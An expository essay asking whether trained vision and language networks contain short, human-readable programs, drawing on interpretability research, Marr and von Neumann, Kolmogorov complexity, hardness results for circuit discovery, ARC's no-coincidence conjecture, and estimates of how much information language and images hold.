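# Whether vision and language can be written as short, readable algorithms

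## What the question asks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers that no person chose. Engineers write the code that combines the numbers, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are right. Such networks recognise photographs, translate between languages and write prose. Training produces numbers, not instructions, so engineers can run a network and inspect every number in it and still not know what procedure it follows.

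Researchers have recovered the procedures that a few very small networks learned. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to add binary numbers, then automatically converted it into eleven lines of Python that add column by column and carry the one, as schoolchildren do. Nobody has extracted such a short program from a network that labels photographs "cat" or "dog". Researchers disagree about whether one exists, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions.

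Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for procedures inside trained networks. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its definition from a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, who write that the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, "potentially in a format as explicit as pseudocode". Pseudocode is a program written in loose English for human readers.

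### The parts of a network

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every photograph. The network computes them in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and usually applies a simple function to each sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Researchers call each entry in a layer's list of activations a neuron.

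A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In symbols,

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i), y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the current input, h_i the hidden state and y_i the output. In the addition network the hidden state is where the carried one sits between columns. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on all the words of a text side by side. Its attention heads are components that set how much information each word draws from each of the words before it.

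An explanation could treat each attention head as a unit, since heads are separate parts with visible jobs, but many heads have several jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) repeats other researchers' doubt that the head is the right unit at all. Many single neurons also have several jobs, so researchers now work mostly with features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes features as activation patterns that a person can interpret, and more plausibly patterns of many neurons firing together than single neurons. For example, one such pattern might become active whenever a text mentions coffee.

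To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the activations of the network being studied. Its middle layer has many more neurons than the layer it reconstructs, and its training penalises it for using more than a few of them at a time. This produces a large dictionary of candidate features and, for each input, a short list of the active ones. The reconstruction is inexact. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a significant approximation error "which shows no signs of going away". An account in terms of features therefore leaves something out, and anyone who claims that the account is short has to say how much it omits.

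### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether vision is "really" a simple algorithm could mean any of these:

1. Does any short program do the task well?
2. Does a given trained network contain a short program, so that a few instructions reproduce what this network computes?
3. Could a person read the program and follow why it works?

A program here means a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can run. The three answers differ even on tasks far easier than vision.

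A short program could in principle play chess perfectly by trying every line of play to the end of the game and picking a move that no reply can punish. David Marr (1977), a vision researcher at MIT, concedes this in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, but adds that the real interest lies in the pieces of computation that people apply to the game. No computer could finish the search, so "does the task well" has to include doing it in a reasonable time. Even a short program that met this standard would not show how a strong player, or a network trained on chess, picks a move. Learning raises a similar problem. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code that trains an image classifier takes fewer than 100 lines, but it yields a classifier only when supplied with photographs, and the code and photographs together are not short.

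*AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, shows the gap between a task and a network trained to do it. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. An obvious short program goes through the list, remembering the two largest numbers so far and their positions. ARC trained a recurrent network with 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons on lists of ten numbers, and it gets the answer right 95.3% of the time. When ARC's researchers studied how it works, they found that five of the neurons track running maxima, some with one number left out. This is useful because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the new maximum is the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that reaches 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of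 the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one, and most of the remaining eleven had dense connections that they could not explain in the same way.

As of that January, the largest network in the collection that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC's standard is strict, because it accepts an explanation only if it leads to a good estimate of the network's accuracy without running the network on examples. Under a looser standard, the five neurons would count for more. But the textbook program would not count as a description of this network under any standard, because the program is always right and the network is wrong on nearly one list in twenty. A faithful explanation gives the same results as the model even when someone alters parts of the model, so it has to reproduce the mistakes too.

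A short program can still be hard to read. Michaud and colleagues print two fourteen-line programs that their method extracted from a network trained to output the sum of the last five numbers it received. The plain one keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them up. The other starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, updates them by rules such as "b becomes b − c − d − e + x + 480", and outputs 483 − d. It is also correct, though few people could tell by looking. A patient reader can check it by measuring each variable from its starting value, which makes the odd constants cancel. It is then possible to see that a single 1 fed into the program raises the output by 1 for exactly five steps and then has no effect. With five variables, this takes a pencil and some time. To get the plain version, Michaud and colleagues first simplified the network's weights through a series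 of transformations that don't change its behaviour.

The two programs for the sum are equally long, but only one is clear at a glance, so being short is not enough for understanding, though it may be necessary. This counts against the view that "to understand is to compress", which *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports a growing number of computer scientists hold. Their view draws on a real result, that any model that predicts data can be used to compress it, and vice versa.

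It is also not settled what reading a large program would involve. Perhaps nobody needs to hold all of it in mind, as long as a person with enough time could answer any particular question about it. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of full understanding, objects that this relaxes the requirement less than it seems to, because to be sure of one answer, the person must also show that no structure elsewhere in the system overturns it, which again takes all the detail. The objection applies most to someone who wants certainty, since a person content with a probable answer can skip parts, at the risk of being wrong about them.

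### Problems whose simplest description is themselves

Addition has a short program because people can state in a sentence or two what addition is. It is unclear whether recognising a cat is that sort of problem. Marr offered a way to think about the difference by dividing a problem's solution into a theory of what a system has to compute and why, and an algorithm for how to compute it. His clearest example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer can compute it step by step with the Fast Fourier Transform, and an optical device can compute it in parallel with light, but the underlying mathematics is the same, so people only have to work it out once. Marr said that a problem that can be divided this way has a Type 1 theory. His examples from vision include Horn's method for recovering an object's shape from its shading, a theory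 of stereo vision, and an analysis of how houseflies orient themselves by sight.

He thought other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. This happens when many processes solve the problem by acting at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". His leading candidate was predicting how a protein folds. Many influences act on the chain as it moves, and at any moment only a few of them matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some influences, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage of the folding.

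Marr then applied the idea to vision and language. He suggested that separating a figure from its background may be a mixture of several subproblems, because it depends on many separate facts about images that derive from the way matter holds together. For texture, Julesz had proposed a clean theory that people can tell two regions apart only if the regions differ in simple statistics of their brightness, either of single points or of pairs of points. But Julesz himself then found textures that differ in the statistics of pairs and still look the same. Marr replaced the theory with a collection of grouping processes that had untidy details and seemingly arbitrary preferences, for instance for vertical or horizontal arrangements. He suspected that English grammar might similarly be a set of useful conventions for turning a many-sided thought into a single string of words, with no deep principle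 behind them.

Marr allowed for a spectrum between the two types. He also saw that finding a Type 1 theory settles the matter but failing to find one does not, since a large and clumsy program that works may contain a simple theory nobody has found. Today's image classifiers fit that description well. They work, which Marr considered the only possible virtue of a Type 2 solution, but their success is not evidence that nothing simpler would work.

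Marr's distinction concerns whether a shorter summary of the processes exists, so a "Type 2" problem can still have a short program. If twenty processes solve a problem and no shorter summary of them exists, the program is a list of twenty processes, which a person could read in an afternoon. If there were twenty million, the list would be too long to read.

Nearly thirty years earlier, John von Neumann had made much the same suggestion about sight in particular in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lightly edited version of a lecture he read at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. He began from a theorem of McCulloch and Pitts about networks of idealised neurons: if someone can describe a behaviour completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, some finite network can produce it. He took the converse to be obvious. It follows that anything such a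 network does can be described in words, and the only remaining question is how long the description is.

Von Neumann used triangles as his example. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise triangles with straight sides. The description keeps growing, and its boundaries stay vague, as one adds triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that consist only of a shaded patch. Recognising triangles is a small part of recognising similar shapes, which is in turn a tiny part of visual analogy. Von Neumann saw no basis for saying whether a full account of visual analogy would fill thousands of volumes or millions. He said that "the connection pattern of the visual brain itself" might be its simplest definition.

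He suggested this only as a possibility, citing the triangles and some results in modern logic that he said pointed the same way. He still thought such systems needed a new, essentially logical theory. (Kolmogorov complexity later gave "simplest description" an exact meaning, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.) If he was right, better tools for analyzing networks would not help, because the networks contain no shorter description to find. But his claim was about a complete account of visual analogy, which no classifier has either. A program that only had to do as well as a classifier could leave out many odd triangles.

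### What researchers expect

Optimists think that researchers can keep finding simpler and more faithful accounts of what networks compute, and that full understanding is worth a large bet. One of them, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team giving a personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, admits that full understanding "might not even be possible". Sceptics such as Lillicrap and Kording think that a network that handles vision or language well has absorbed too much irregular detail about the world for any compact account of the network to work. Others, including Google DeepMind's team, expect partial success. They think that incomplete understanding is already useful, and they don't rule out near-complete reverse-engineering but consider it still "far out of reach".

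## What theory says about whether a short program exists

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs x and stops. It is the exact version of von Neumann's "simplest description". The object can be anything a computer can store, such as a photograph, the weights of a network, or a table of a network's answers to every possible input. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record.

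Most strings, like the coin flips, have no program much shorter than themselves. We can prove this by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string. For example, fewer than one in a thousand 20-bit strings has a program shorter than ten bits.

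The counting argument does not rule out a short program for vision, because it covers tables drawn at random, and real tasks are not chosen that way. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, can take 2^784 forms, so a full table of answers to "is this a seven?" has 2^784 entries. Almost every table of that size needs about 2^784 bits to describe, but a digit-recognising network with a million 32-bit weights fixes its whole table in 32 million bits. The table of any working network is therefore very far from typical. It remains open whether the 32 million bits could shrink to a few thousand, and the counting argument does not help settle that.

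The definition depends on the choice of language, though less than one might fear. Suppose that A and B are two general-purpose programming languages. Someone can write an interpreter, a program in A that reads programs in B and runs them. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is then an A program for x, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is essentially the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found in the 1960s. For an object of several billion bits, an interpreter of a few hundred thousand bits makes hardly any difference. For an eleven-line program it can make all the difference. A language could have "is this a cat?" as a primitive, an operation that programs may use without spelling out how it works. Recognising cats would then take one line, but the interpreter would have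 to contain a cat recogniser, so a claim that a program is short means little until one knows what its language already includes.

### Why nobody can prove that a short program is missing

One can show that K(x) is small by writing a short program and running it to confirm that it outputs x. Showing that K(x) is large is much harder. One cannot try all the shorter programs, because some of them run forever and there is no general method for identifying which ones.

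Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that there is a limit to the lower bounds we can prove on K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. For any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer can list, there is a number L such that no proof from those axioms establishes K(x) > L for any particular x. To see why, suppose there were such a proof for every L. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > L for some particular x, and print that x. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and L, but writing L down takes only about log₂ L bits, so for a large enough L the whole program is shorter than L bits. This is a contradiction, because the program prints x and K(x) > L means that no program that short can do so.

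L is small by the standards of neural networks. The usual axioms of mathematics and a proof checker fit in a modest file, and L is not much bigger than that. So nobody can prove from those axioms that reproducing a particular image classifier's answers takes a program of at least, say, ten megabytes. The counting argument shows that nearly all long random strings need a program longer than that, but it doesn't prove this for any particular string.

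Chaitin's limit therefore gives some mathematical support to Marr's remark that failing to find a simple theory settles nothing. The limit applies only to programs that may run for any length of time. If the program has to finish within a fixed number of steps, one could in principle run every candidate and see that none of them works, but there are 2^1000 candidates of 1,000 bits, which is too many to run. In practice, the evidence comes from failed searches, and how much a failure counts depends on how good the search was.

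### Short recipes that explain nothing

Some very capable networks have short programs, if the programs are allowed to run for any length of time. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random weights and learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. If engineers control every source of randomness in this kind of training, so that repeating it gives the same network, then the training code, the rules of Go and the random seed (the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices) determine every weight. Together they form a program that might be a few thousand lines long, whereas the network has tens of millions of weights. The network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, can't be greater than the length of this program.

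The Go recipe is also perfectly faithful to its network, reproducing even its mistakes. The textbook program for finding the second-largest number failed as an account of ARC's network because the program is always correct, so it can't reproduce that network's mistakes.

The training recipe doesn't explain how the network plays. Running it means repeating the whole training, with millions of games, before evaluating a single position. Someone who has read every line knows roughly why the network is strong, since training rewarded it for predicting winners and for favoring moves that a search ranked highly. But they don't know why it rates one move above another in a given position. To find out, they would still have to run the recipe and study the resulting weights.

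Exhaustive search is as short for Go as for chess, and as hopeless, with around 10^170 legal positions. A limit on running time excludes the search and the recipe alike. (Researchers have also defined measures of structure for observers with limited computation.)

Image classifiers lack even the short but useless kind of recipe that exists for Go. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that the rules of Go generate the training games, whereas the recipe for an image classifier has to include its photographs.

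### Does learning from examples imply a simple rule?

Optimists argue from generalisation, the ability of a trained classifier to label photographs that were not in its training data. A memorised list of answers could not do that, so they conclude that the network must have learned a rule, and that a rule learned from relatively few examples must be simple. Many interpretability researchers make a stronger claim, that deep learning works because it is a practical form of program synthesis, an automatic search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that account for the data.

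This follows from another counting argument. Fewer than 2^(s+1) networks have a description of at most s bits. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets n random examples all right with probability (1−ε)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Once n is well above s/ε, it is unlikely that any network with such a short description and this error rate fits all the examples by luck. So a network that has a short description and fits all the examples is probably right about most new inputs.

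Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, turned this into a theorem. They defined a small language, in effect a restricted Python with whole-number variables, loops, one-line "if" statements, addition and comparison. They showed how to convert any program in it into a network of ReLU neurons that gives the same answers for inputs up to a chosen size. If the program has L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the network can be described in at most order L³V² ln B bits. Suppose the program labels n random examples, and we pick the network with the shortest description among all those that fit the examples perfectly. The chance that this network gets a new example wrong is at most of order L³V² ln B / n.

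The main example is testing whether a number is prime. The program multiplies together every pair of numbers from 2 up to the input and checks whether any product equals the input. For inputs between 1 and N, the error rate of the shortest network is at most of order (ln N)/n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would have an error rate of about 1/ln N. The result is therefore informative only when n is much larger than (ln N)². For numbers up to a billion, (ln N)² is about 430, though the formula leaves out a constant factor that could be large.

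The theorem shows that short programs generalise well. The optimists' argument depends on the converse, that good generalisation implies a short program, which is false in general. Suppose a learner starts with two enormous tables of random answers and knows that one of them is correct. A dozen examples will almost certainly identify the correct one, yet neither table has a short program. The examples only had to supply one bit, because the learner already contained everything else.

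Unlike this learner, networks start from random weights, which contain no information about cats. If a short training program turns n examples into a network, then the program, the random seed and the examples together describe that network, which puts an upper bound on the length of its shortest description. The bound would be low if a few dozen examples were enough, but ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has over a million photographs, and the bound includes all of them. Like the recipe for Go, this description also wouldn't help a reader understand how the network works.

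The network in the theorem also differs from the networks that people train. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, with no guarantee of finding the shortest description. Chatterjee and Sudijono nevertheless cite several results in which networks tend towards simple functions. This tendency seems to depend on details of the design. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite earlier research in which networks that use ReLU tend towards simple functions, while networks that apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, to each sum tend towards complex ones.

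The best evidence for the program-synthesis view comes from cases where researchers examined the inside of a network and found the program. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network was trained on about 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised these first and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training it began to get the rest right, and around the same time a regular structure appeared in its weights. This structure places the numbers on a circle and adds them by adding angles. The memorised answers already fitted the training pairs, so something other than fit must have favoured the circular method.

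I take this as good evidence that training can find a short program where one exists. But we already knew that addition has a short rule, so it isn't evidence about whether recognising cats has one. Chatterjee and Sudijono motivate their noise-free setting by observing that images and text have apparent structure and very little noise. Low noise means only that the picture determines the right label. The label could still depend on a million separate facts about fur, ears and lighting, and then the task would have no short program despite being noise-free.

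### Could anyone find the program?

Even if a short, fast program exists, it may be impractical to find, and cryptography relies on this. A pseudorandom function combines a public procedure, perhaps a page or two of code, with a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Anyone who has the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient method can tell its outputs from random bits, even after testing many chosen inputs. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such functions, on the widely held assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. So a table of outputs can have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity and still look patternless to everyone without the key.

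The example is less worrying for vision because a network trained on a pseudorandom function would learn nothing useful about new inputs, whereas networks do learn to recognise cats in new images. Researchers can also examine a network's weights, not only its answers, but that isn't always enough. Dunbar and Aaronson note that, in the worst case, someone can obfuscate a model cryptographically, scrambling it so that inspecting its internals reveals nothing.

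Ordinary networks are not scrambled on purpose, but searching them is also hard. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a network contains a small circuit for a given input. A circuit here is a set of at most u neurons that still produces the network's output for that input when run alone. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

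Their proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, contains k points with a line between every two. From the graph they build a four-layer network with one neuron for each point, one for each line, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a working circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the k points exist, which is 17 neurons when k is 5. Anyone who could quickly find small circuits could therefore quickly find the points. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, again assuming that the hard problems really are hard.

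Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended this to many other kinds of circuit search. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a disagreement on any input. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. They also found a weaker goal that a fast method can meet. It can find a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one neuron the circuit can't do without, though the other neurons may be unnecessary.

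They suspect that existing tools find this weaker kind of circuit. An automatic method by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes. It runs fast, so it is unlikely to be solving the hard problem. If so, this would also explain why a circuit often passes the tests on one dataset and then fails on other inputs.

These theorems don't rule out a short program for vision. They cover the worst case over all networks made of plain layers of neurons, and trained networks could be much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. More importantly, a circuit in their sense is a subset of the network's own neurons, and a short program need not be one. Someone who already suspects that a network carries the one when it adds can test that idea directly, without searching through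 subsets. Nor is the difficulty of finding a small circuit evidence that none exists, since the networks in the proof often contain one. The safer conclusion is the one Adolfi and colleagues drew in 2024, that being able to observe and alter everything in a network doesn't make it easy to extract what the network contains.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

An optimist could claim only that explanations exist and that a computer can check them, without claiming that they can be found quickly. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes a claim of this kind precise. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be threes, instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

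The conjecture is about Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of simple gates that operate on bits, and are a different thing from circuits of neurons. A Boolean circuit is reversible if each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of what it receives), such that:

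- for every C for which P(C) is true, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The outrageous coincidence here is P(C), the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 1 in 2^n chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none of them does would be roughly e^(−2^n). With n = 10, about a million inputs should produce about a thousand hits, and the chance of no hits is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is, in effect, that every circuit with the property has some reason of this sort that can be given in the advice.

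ARC chose this odd property after first trying circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could handle those by testing a few random inputs, without advice or any insight into the circuit.

The conjecture requires 99% rather than 100% because with 100% it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. With 99%, V can accept strong evidence in place of proof. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. It has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and the only evidence for them is the untouched bits. Those without the property have the same untouched bits, so V will presumably accept them as well.

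Dunbar and Aaronson think the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. The Alignment Research Center treats a trained network's low error as a surprising property of the same kind, and concedes that a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense.

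The conjecture allows the advice to be longer than the circuit. ARC believes that advice of roughly the circuit's length would be enough, but for a large network that is still billions of bits, and ARC does not require that a human be able to understand any of it. So the conjecture could be true even if vision has no short program.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 but had not worked on it directly for a while when it published *A computational no-coincidence principle* in 2025. The conjecture was still open when Dunbar and Aaronson wrote their paper in October 2025. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Dunbar and Aaronson took a step towards a version for neural networks by working out which networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs,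 as random reversible circuits do. Very wide and deep networks qualify if the function applied to each sum averages zero when its inputs follow a bell curve. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only after a constant is subtracted. The coincidence they propose is that no input in a given set yields an output whose entries are all negative.

ARC's researchers have moved on to a related idea, which *Low probability estimation*, a talk about their work, calls the "matching sampling principle". It is the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that exploits the network's structure can do so at least as well. *refuting NCP*, an informal note, disputes the underlying intuition. It predicts that the no-coincidence principle will be false in general, but true of many roughly compressible systems for uninteresting reasons.

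## How much information vision and language seem to need

Nobody can prove that a large network has no short equivalent, so people who doubt that one exists argue from how much a capable system has to know. Lillicrap and Kording start with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though a player who follows three rules in order of importance never loses. Go players also have rules of thumb, but their long effort to distil the game into instruction books has largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording think a list of rules for unbeatable Go would be so long that nobody can know its length. They also think the list is heavy-tailed, meaning that however many of the best rules a player learns, the remaining ones would still improve their play a lot.

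Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so no shorter statement produces them all. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and people have similar knowledge about each. A system that matched people would need most of this knowledge. It would also have to play Go, so it should be even harder to compress than a network that only plays Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect compact models only where the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we turn our heads.

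The balloon example is weaker for vision than for language, because a classifier that only labels photographs doesn't need information about the song or the clowns. It needs information about what balloons look like, which may also take many separate facts, but the example doesn't show that. The Go example rests only on people's failure to find good rules. Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody now has an "intermediate language" in which people could write high-level code that builds a strong image recogniser or Go player without training, but they allow that someone may yet find one.

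### A speaker's knowledge of English

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much information a speaker learns. For each part of the language, they calculated the difference in bits between a learner's estimated uncertainty before learning it and an adult's remaining uncertainty. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

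| Part of the language | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The total depends almost entirely on word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Using distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations, they estimate that locating a word's meaning takes about one bit per dimension. A vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms then needs 40,000 × 300 = 12 million bits. For their low estimate, they assume that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word names which concept.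 Picking one of the 40,000! possible pairings takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 554,000.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimate the other parts with different methods. For the sound of a word, a statistical model that predicts each sound from the previous ones needs 16 bits per word, and they guess that a better model would need 10. For word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. People answered correctly 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi took this to mean that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

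The syntax figure is surprisingly small, at 697 bits, about as much information as 87 typed characters. Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English and counted the ways to group each sentence's words into nested pairs. A three-word sentence has two groupings, so picking the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 groupings and takes 14 bits. The 697 bits are the sum for all the sentences.

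But a list of 111 correct groupings cannot parse a new sentence. That would also take a program that applies English grammar, which the 697 bits don't include. They measure how much the learner has to find out if it already has machinery that can generalise from the answers. As with the choice of programming language, the count leaves out whatever information that machinery contains.

*How much information is in a language?* (undated), a critique of Mollica and Piantadosi's 1.5-megabyte estimate, praises the idea but calls the assumptions unconvincing. It also says that everything except word meanings would fit in less than 62 kilobytes, far less than a short novel. The estimate leaves out, among other things, how people use context to work out what a speaker means, and which words are likely to follow which. Language models are trained to predict which words come next, so 1.5 megabytes is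 not an estimate of how much information a language model needs.

### How far image classifiers shrink

For vision, researchers have mostly tried to make trained networks smaller. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that nobody could readily shrink a network for ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

Studies of intrinsic dimension measure how many adjustable numbers a task needs. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, started with random weights θ₀ and allowed training to change them only through the formula

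θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a list of d numbers and P is a random matrix that stays fixed. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives 90% of the network's usual performance. A network with about 199,000 weights needed only 750 numbers to reach this level on handwritten digits. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them, it needed about 190,000. Real digits therefore have far more regularity than random labels. The 750 numbers aren't readable, though, since each one changes all the weights at once.

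Researchers can also use compressed networks to prove guarantees about accuracy on new photographs, through a counting argument that links short descriptions to good generalisation. Zhou and colleagues (2019) compressed an ImageNet classifier from about six megabytes to about 450 kilobytes and proved that its error rate on new photographs was below 96.5%. Guessing among a thousand categories gives an error rate of 99.9%, so the guarantee is real but very weak. A much shorter description would have given a much stronger guarantee, but their method did not compress the network that far.

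To compare these sizes with programs, suppose a page of code has 50 lines of 40 characters, at 8 bits per character, or 16,000 bits in total. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess would then fill about 780 pages, 750 of them with word meanings. Their low and high estimates would fill about 50 and 2,500 pages, and the compressed classifier would fill about 230. These counts assume that every bit carries information. Readable code also has comments, repeated names and blank space, so it would probably need several times as many pages for the same content.

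### What language models store

Language models are much larger than either. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about two bits of facts per parameter after enough repetition. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random bit strings, which can only be memorized because they contain no patterns, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 1.8 million of the same pages. Writing good prose may require far less than this capacity.

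Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of how much there is to learn in a body of data. Suppose someone wants to write the data down in as few bits as possible, using a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset and runs within a time limit T. The total cost is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program, X is the data, and E means an average over the datasets that could have come up. The second term is the number of bits it takes to specify the data once the reader has the program. Epiplexity is the length |P| of the program that makes the total smallest. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to anyone with that much computing time.

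A picture of a cat with its pixels shuffled has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program for it treats the pixels as noise. The same is true of a good pseudorandom generator's output when the observer has limited computing time and doesn't have the key.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and charge for the information that each one picks up during training. Their simpler estimate is

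|P| ≈ Σᵢ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

where Zᵢ is the i-th training example, Pᵢ the network just before it sees that example, and P_M the final network. On a graph of the network's prediction error during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the error never falls, the network has learned nothing. If it falls quickly and then stops, there was little to learn. A stricter method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to guide it, and its estimates are usually several times smaller.

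With the stricter method, web text had the highest epiplexity of three datasets, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. Each dataset had 5 billion tokens, the units a model reads, such as characters or pixels. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly exact pixel values.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combine the simpler estimate with published scaling laws, formulas fitted to how the error falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited computing power, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens approaches

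β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for text, or 11 gigabytes. For images described pixel by pixel they give between 1.3 and 5 billion bits, depending on the resolution, and for images first converted into codes for larger patches, about 14 billion. At 500 pages to a volume, the text figure fills about 11,000 volumes, which is on the scale that von Neumann imagined for visual analogy.

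These figures depend on the amount of data and on what is being predicted. Ten times as much text would raise the text figure about fivefold, because rarer patterns become worth learning when there is more text to encode. The image figures are for predicting pixels, and a program that only had to label images could ignore most of the information that helps with that. Finzi and colleagues define a version of the measure for predicting labels from images, which would suit classifiers better, but they don't use it to compare text with images.

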